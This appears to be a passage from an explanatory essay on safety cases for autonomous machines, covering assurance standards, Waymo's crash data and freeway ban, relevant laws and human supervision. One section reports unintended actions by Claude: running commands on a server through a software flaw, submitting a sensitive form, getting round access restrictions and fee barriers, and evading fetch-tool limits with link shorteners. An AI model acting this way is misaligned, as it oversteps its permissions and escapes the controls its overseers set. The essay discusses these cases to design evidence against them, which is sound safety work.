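The main published guidance accepts proofs as evidence but doesn't require them. In a 2020 workshop report that drew on more than 100 participants, Topcu and colleagues allow for proofs about an autonomous machine's control software but expect only statistical evidence about perception by neural networks. They therefore call for ways to combine the two into a guarantee about the whole machine. The hospital's safety case combines them by hand, which leaves it dependent on the weak assumption that the sensors fail independently.

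The report also describes a dilemma for regulators. Nobody should deploy autonomous machines at scale without proper assurance, but complete assurance is impossible without deployment at scale. Topcu and colleagues suggest that regulators can help by taking calculated risks. They warn that weak requirements endanger the public now, while overly strict ones may stifle useful technology.

The University of York's method is called SACE, short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative method with eight stages, for systems that make decisions without direct human control in complex but known settings. The stages cover:

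1. the operating context
2. hazardous scenarios
3. a safe operating concept
4. safety requirements
5. the design
6. hazardous failures
7. operation outside the intended context
8. verification

In stage 7, developers argue that the machine will recognise its limits and respond safely. Proofs belong mainly in stage 8, where developers choose and justify their own methods. A proof that the robot can always reach a stopping place would fit there.

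UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case built from claims, according to ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). The first edition appeared in 2020, and the third, from March 2023, added driverless lorries. Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, calls the approach goal-based, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. Developers have to show that their vehicle avoids pedestrians, for example, but they decide how to show it. They can therefore use a proof, and Topcu and colleagues credit the standard with encouraging formal techniques that make gaps in their coverage explicit.

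The standard includes long lists of hazards and other matters to consider. According to its scope, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, these lists are not exhaustive, and meeting the standard's requirements may not be enough for an acceptable safety case. Developers audit themselves and then obtain an independent assessment. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may work for the same company, and that companies that conform receive no certificate and need not announce their conformance. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside assessor, which seems wise given the risk of confirmation bias.

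*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that describes assurance cases as the most suitable way to organise evidence about increasingly autonomous systems. The paper notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, by contrast, did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

### Millions of miles and a closed lane

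Waymo, the robotaxi company, has more field data than almost any of its competitors. In Waymo's analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of about 1,020). They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58).

An independent analysis by IIHS reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Both analyses depend on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily, and IIHS warns that the American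 reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

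Waymo had already reviewed six similar incidents from April. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the company recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive at speed into closed lanes. It stopped freeway rides in May and gradually resumed them from late July, after making corrections. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes California's Department of Motor Vehicles as describing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite those corrections.

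The crash figures are consistent with the ban. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles. Waymo also said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have appeared in crash statistics. But three incursions without harm are weak evidence that incursions are harmless, because at 95% confidence the chance of harm in each one could still be as high as 63%.

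Without a supervisor, it is essential that the car recognises when it is somewhere it shouldn't be, and the incidents concern this claim. The recall notice gives two possible causes. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards. A proof could help with the second cause, since AJPF found a fault of this kind when researchers removed an aircraft's priority for collision avoidance. A proof would help little with the first, which is a perception problem.

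Proofs and field data have quite different gaps:

| Situation | What a proof covers | What field data cover |
|---|---|---|
| A rare combination of events that the model includes | Every case | Perhaps no case at all |
| An event missing from the model | Nothing | The event, once it has happened |
| A new software version | Nothing, until someone repeats the proof | Mostly older versions |
| A new setting, such as freeways | The new setting, if the model still fits | Nothing, until the miles accumulate |
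| Mistakes in perception | Very little | Their effects in the settings driven so far |

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its total mileage. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes for statistical comparison. Both points are fair, so the figures are strong evidence about the fleet as a whole but weaker evidence about the software version a passenger rides in today.

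Very rare outcomes need even more data. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over Waymo's distance. A system only as safe as those drivers would have about a 7% chance of having none, so even a record with no fatal crashes would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

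Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and uses its crash record only to check the process later. On surface streets, that check has gone well. On freeways, the second round of incursions is evidence that the safety case was wrong about construction zones and that the first attempt to repair it had failed.

### Agents that act through software

A safety case for a software agent needs similar claims, although the agent's setting consists of accounts, websites and permissions instead of roads. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups some unintended actions by Claude into four categories. Each points to a claim that a safety case would have to support:

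| Unintended action | Claim the safety case needs | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The agent acts only on systems it has permission to use | Proofs about network controls, and attempts to break them |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | The agent submits nothing sensitive without approval | Proof that the approval step always runs, and tests of whether the agent recognises sensitive forms |
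| Working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | The agent treats a restriction as a reason to stop | Tests of behaviour |
| Using link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | The same limits apply to every route to a page | Proofs about the tool, including redirected links |

The last category shows how a correct proof could mislead. Suppose somebody proves that a tool always refuses every address on a list. If the agent submits a short link that redirects to a listed page, the tool fetches the page because the short link itself isn't on the list. The theorem is still true, but the specification should have covered the page that the tool finally reaches.

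Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Like the harmless incursions on the freeway, they don't establish that the next case will be harmless. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. This makes the claim about the setting much easier to support, because an agent without internet access can't submit a real form, but it also makes the tests less like ordinary use.

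A software agent can usually reach a safe state more easily than a vehicle can, because most agents can stop and report the problem. The exception is an agent in the middle of a job, such as one that has cancelled a booking but not yet refunded the fare. Its safety case would have to show that it can finish or undo what it has started.

### What the law requires

None of the laws described here requires a mathematical proof. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines. Where relevant, a mobile machine with an autonomous mode must let a remote supervisor receive information from it and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position, though the supervisor doesn't have to watch it all the time. An independent body must assess machines that use self-evolving machine learning for safety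 functions.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. They must also design each system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, not relying on it too much, and overriding or stopping it. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the current text may set different dates.

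Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives. The Act takes effect in stages. As of June 2025, the government planned passenger pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027.

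"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the one in Waymo's comparison, which uses all human drivers in an area, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says nobody has good figures for how far such drivers travel. An 82% reduction against the average driver would therefore be a very good start for a company in Britain, but not enough to show that it meets the standard.

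California regulates more directly. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter criteria for safety readiness and new standards for remote staff. Emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter and must leave if already inside. Such a zone is much easier to formalise than a row of traffic cones. A developer could prove that the planner never chooses a route into a declared zone, but would have to test whether the declaration reaches every car in time.

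### Keeping a person in charge

The case for keeping a person in charge is that people can notice what the model leaves out and can take responsibility. A nurse, for example, can see that a patient is lying on the floor even if no one listed that possibility. Topcu and colleagues consider the law undeveloped on who is responsible when a fully autonomous system causes harm. They want machines that work with people, and argue that the best human-machine team should outperform the best human or the best machine alone.

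Human supervision also fails, often because the machine performs well. IIHS notes that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, so drivers' attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a safety driver, but she was looking at her phone. People also don't always improve on a machine's advice, as the mid-air collision over Überlingen showed.

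Suppose the hospital robot would hit someone on one trip in 10,000 if nobody intervened. A nurse who watches 100 trips a day would see a dangerous mistake about once every 100 days. If she catches nine mistakes in ten, collisions fall to one in 100,000 trips, which just meets the hospital's limit. If boredom lowers her catch rate to five in ten, collisions rise to one in 20,000 trips, five times the limit. The safety case therefore also has to show that the nurse stays attentive enough to catch nine mistakes in ten, and the hospital would have to test this by staging mistakes, just as it has to test the sensors.

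Many systems that people call autonomous still rely on people for some help. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information in unusual situations, and Reimer says that for this reason "it is not autonomous driving". Remote help can free a stuck car, but it may take time to arrive, and the car has to remain safe until then. The safety case must therefore still show that the car can recognise its limits and reach a safe state.

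How much a person can contribute depends mainly on whether the agent can wait. An airline's agent can hold a large refund for an hour until a clerk approves it, though this helps only if the clerk has few enough requests to consider each one. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 145 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over. The hospital robot makes both kinds of decision. A nurse can approve a new route the day before, but the robot has to brake for the patient on the floor by itself.
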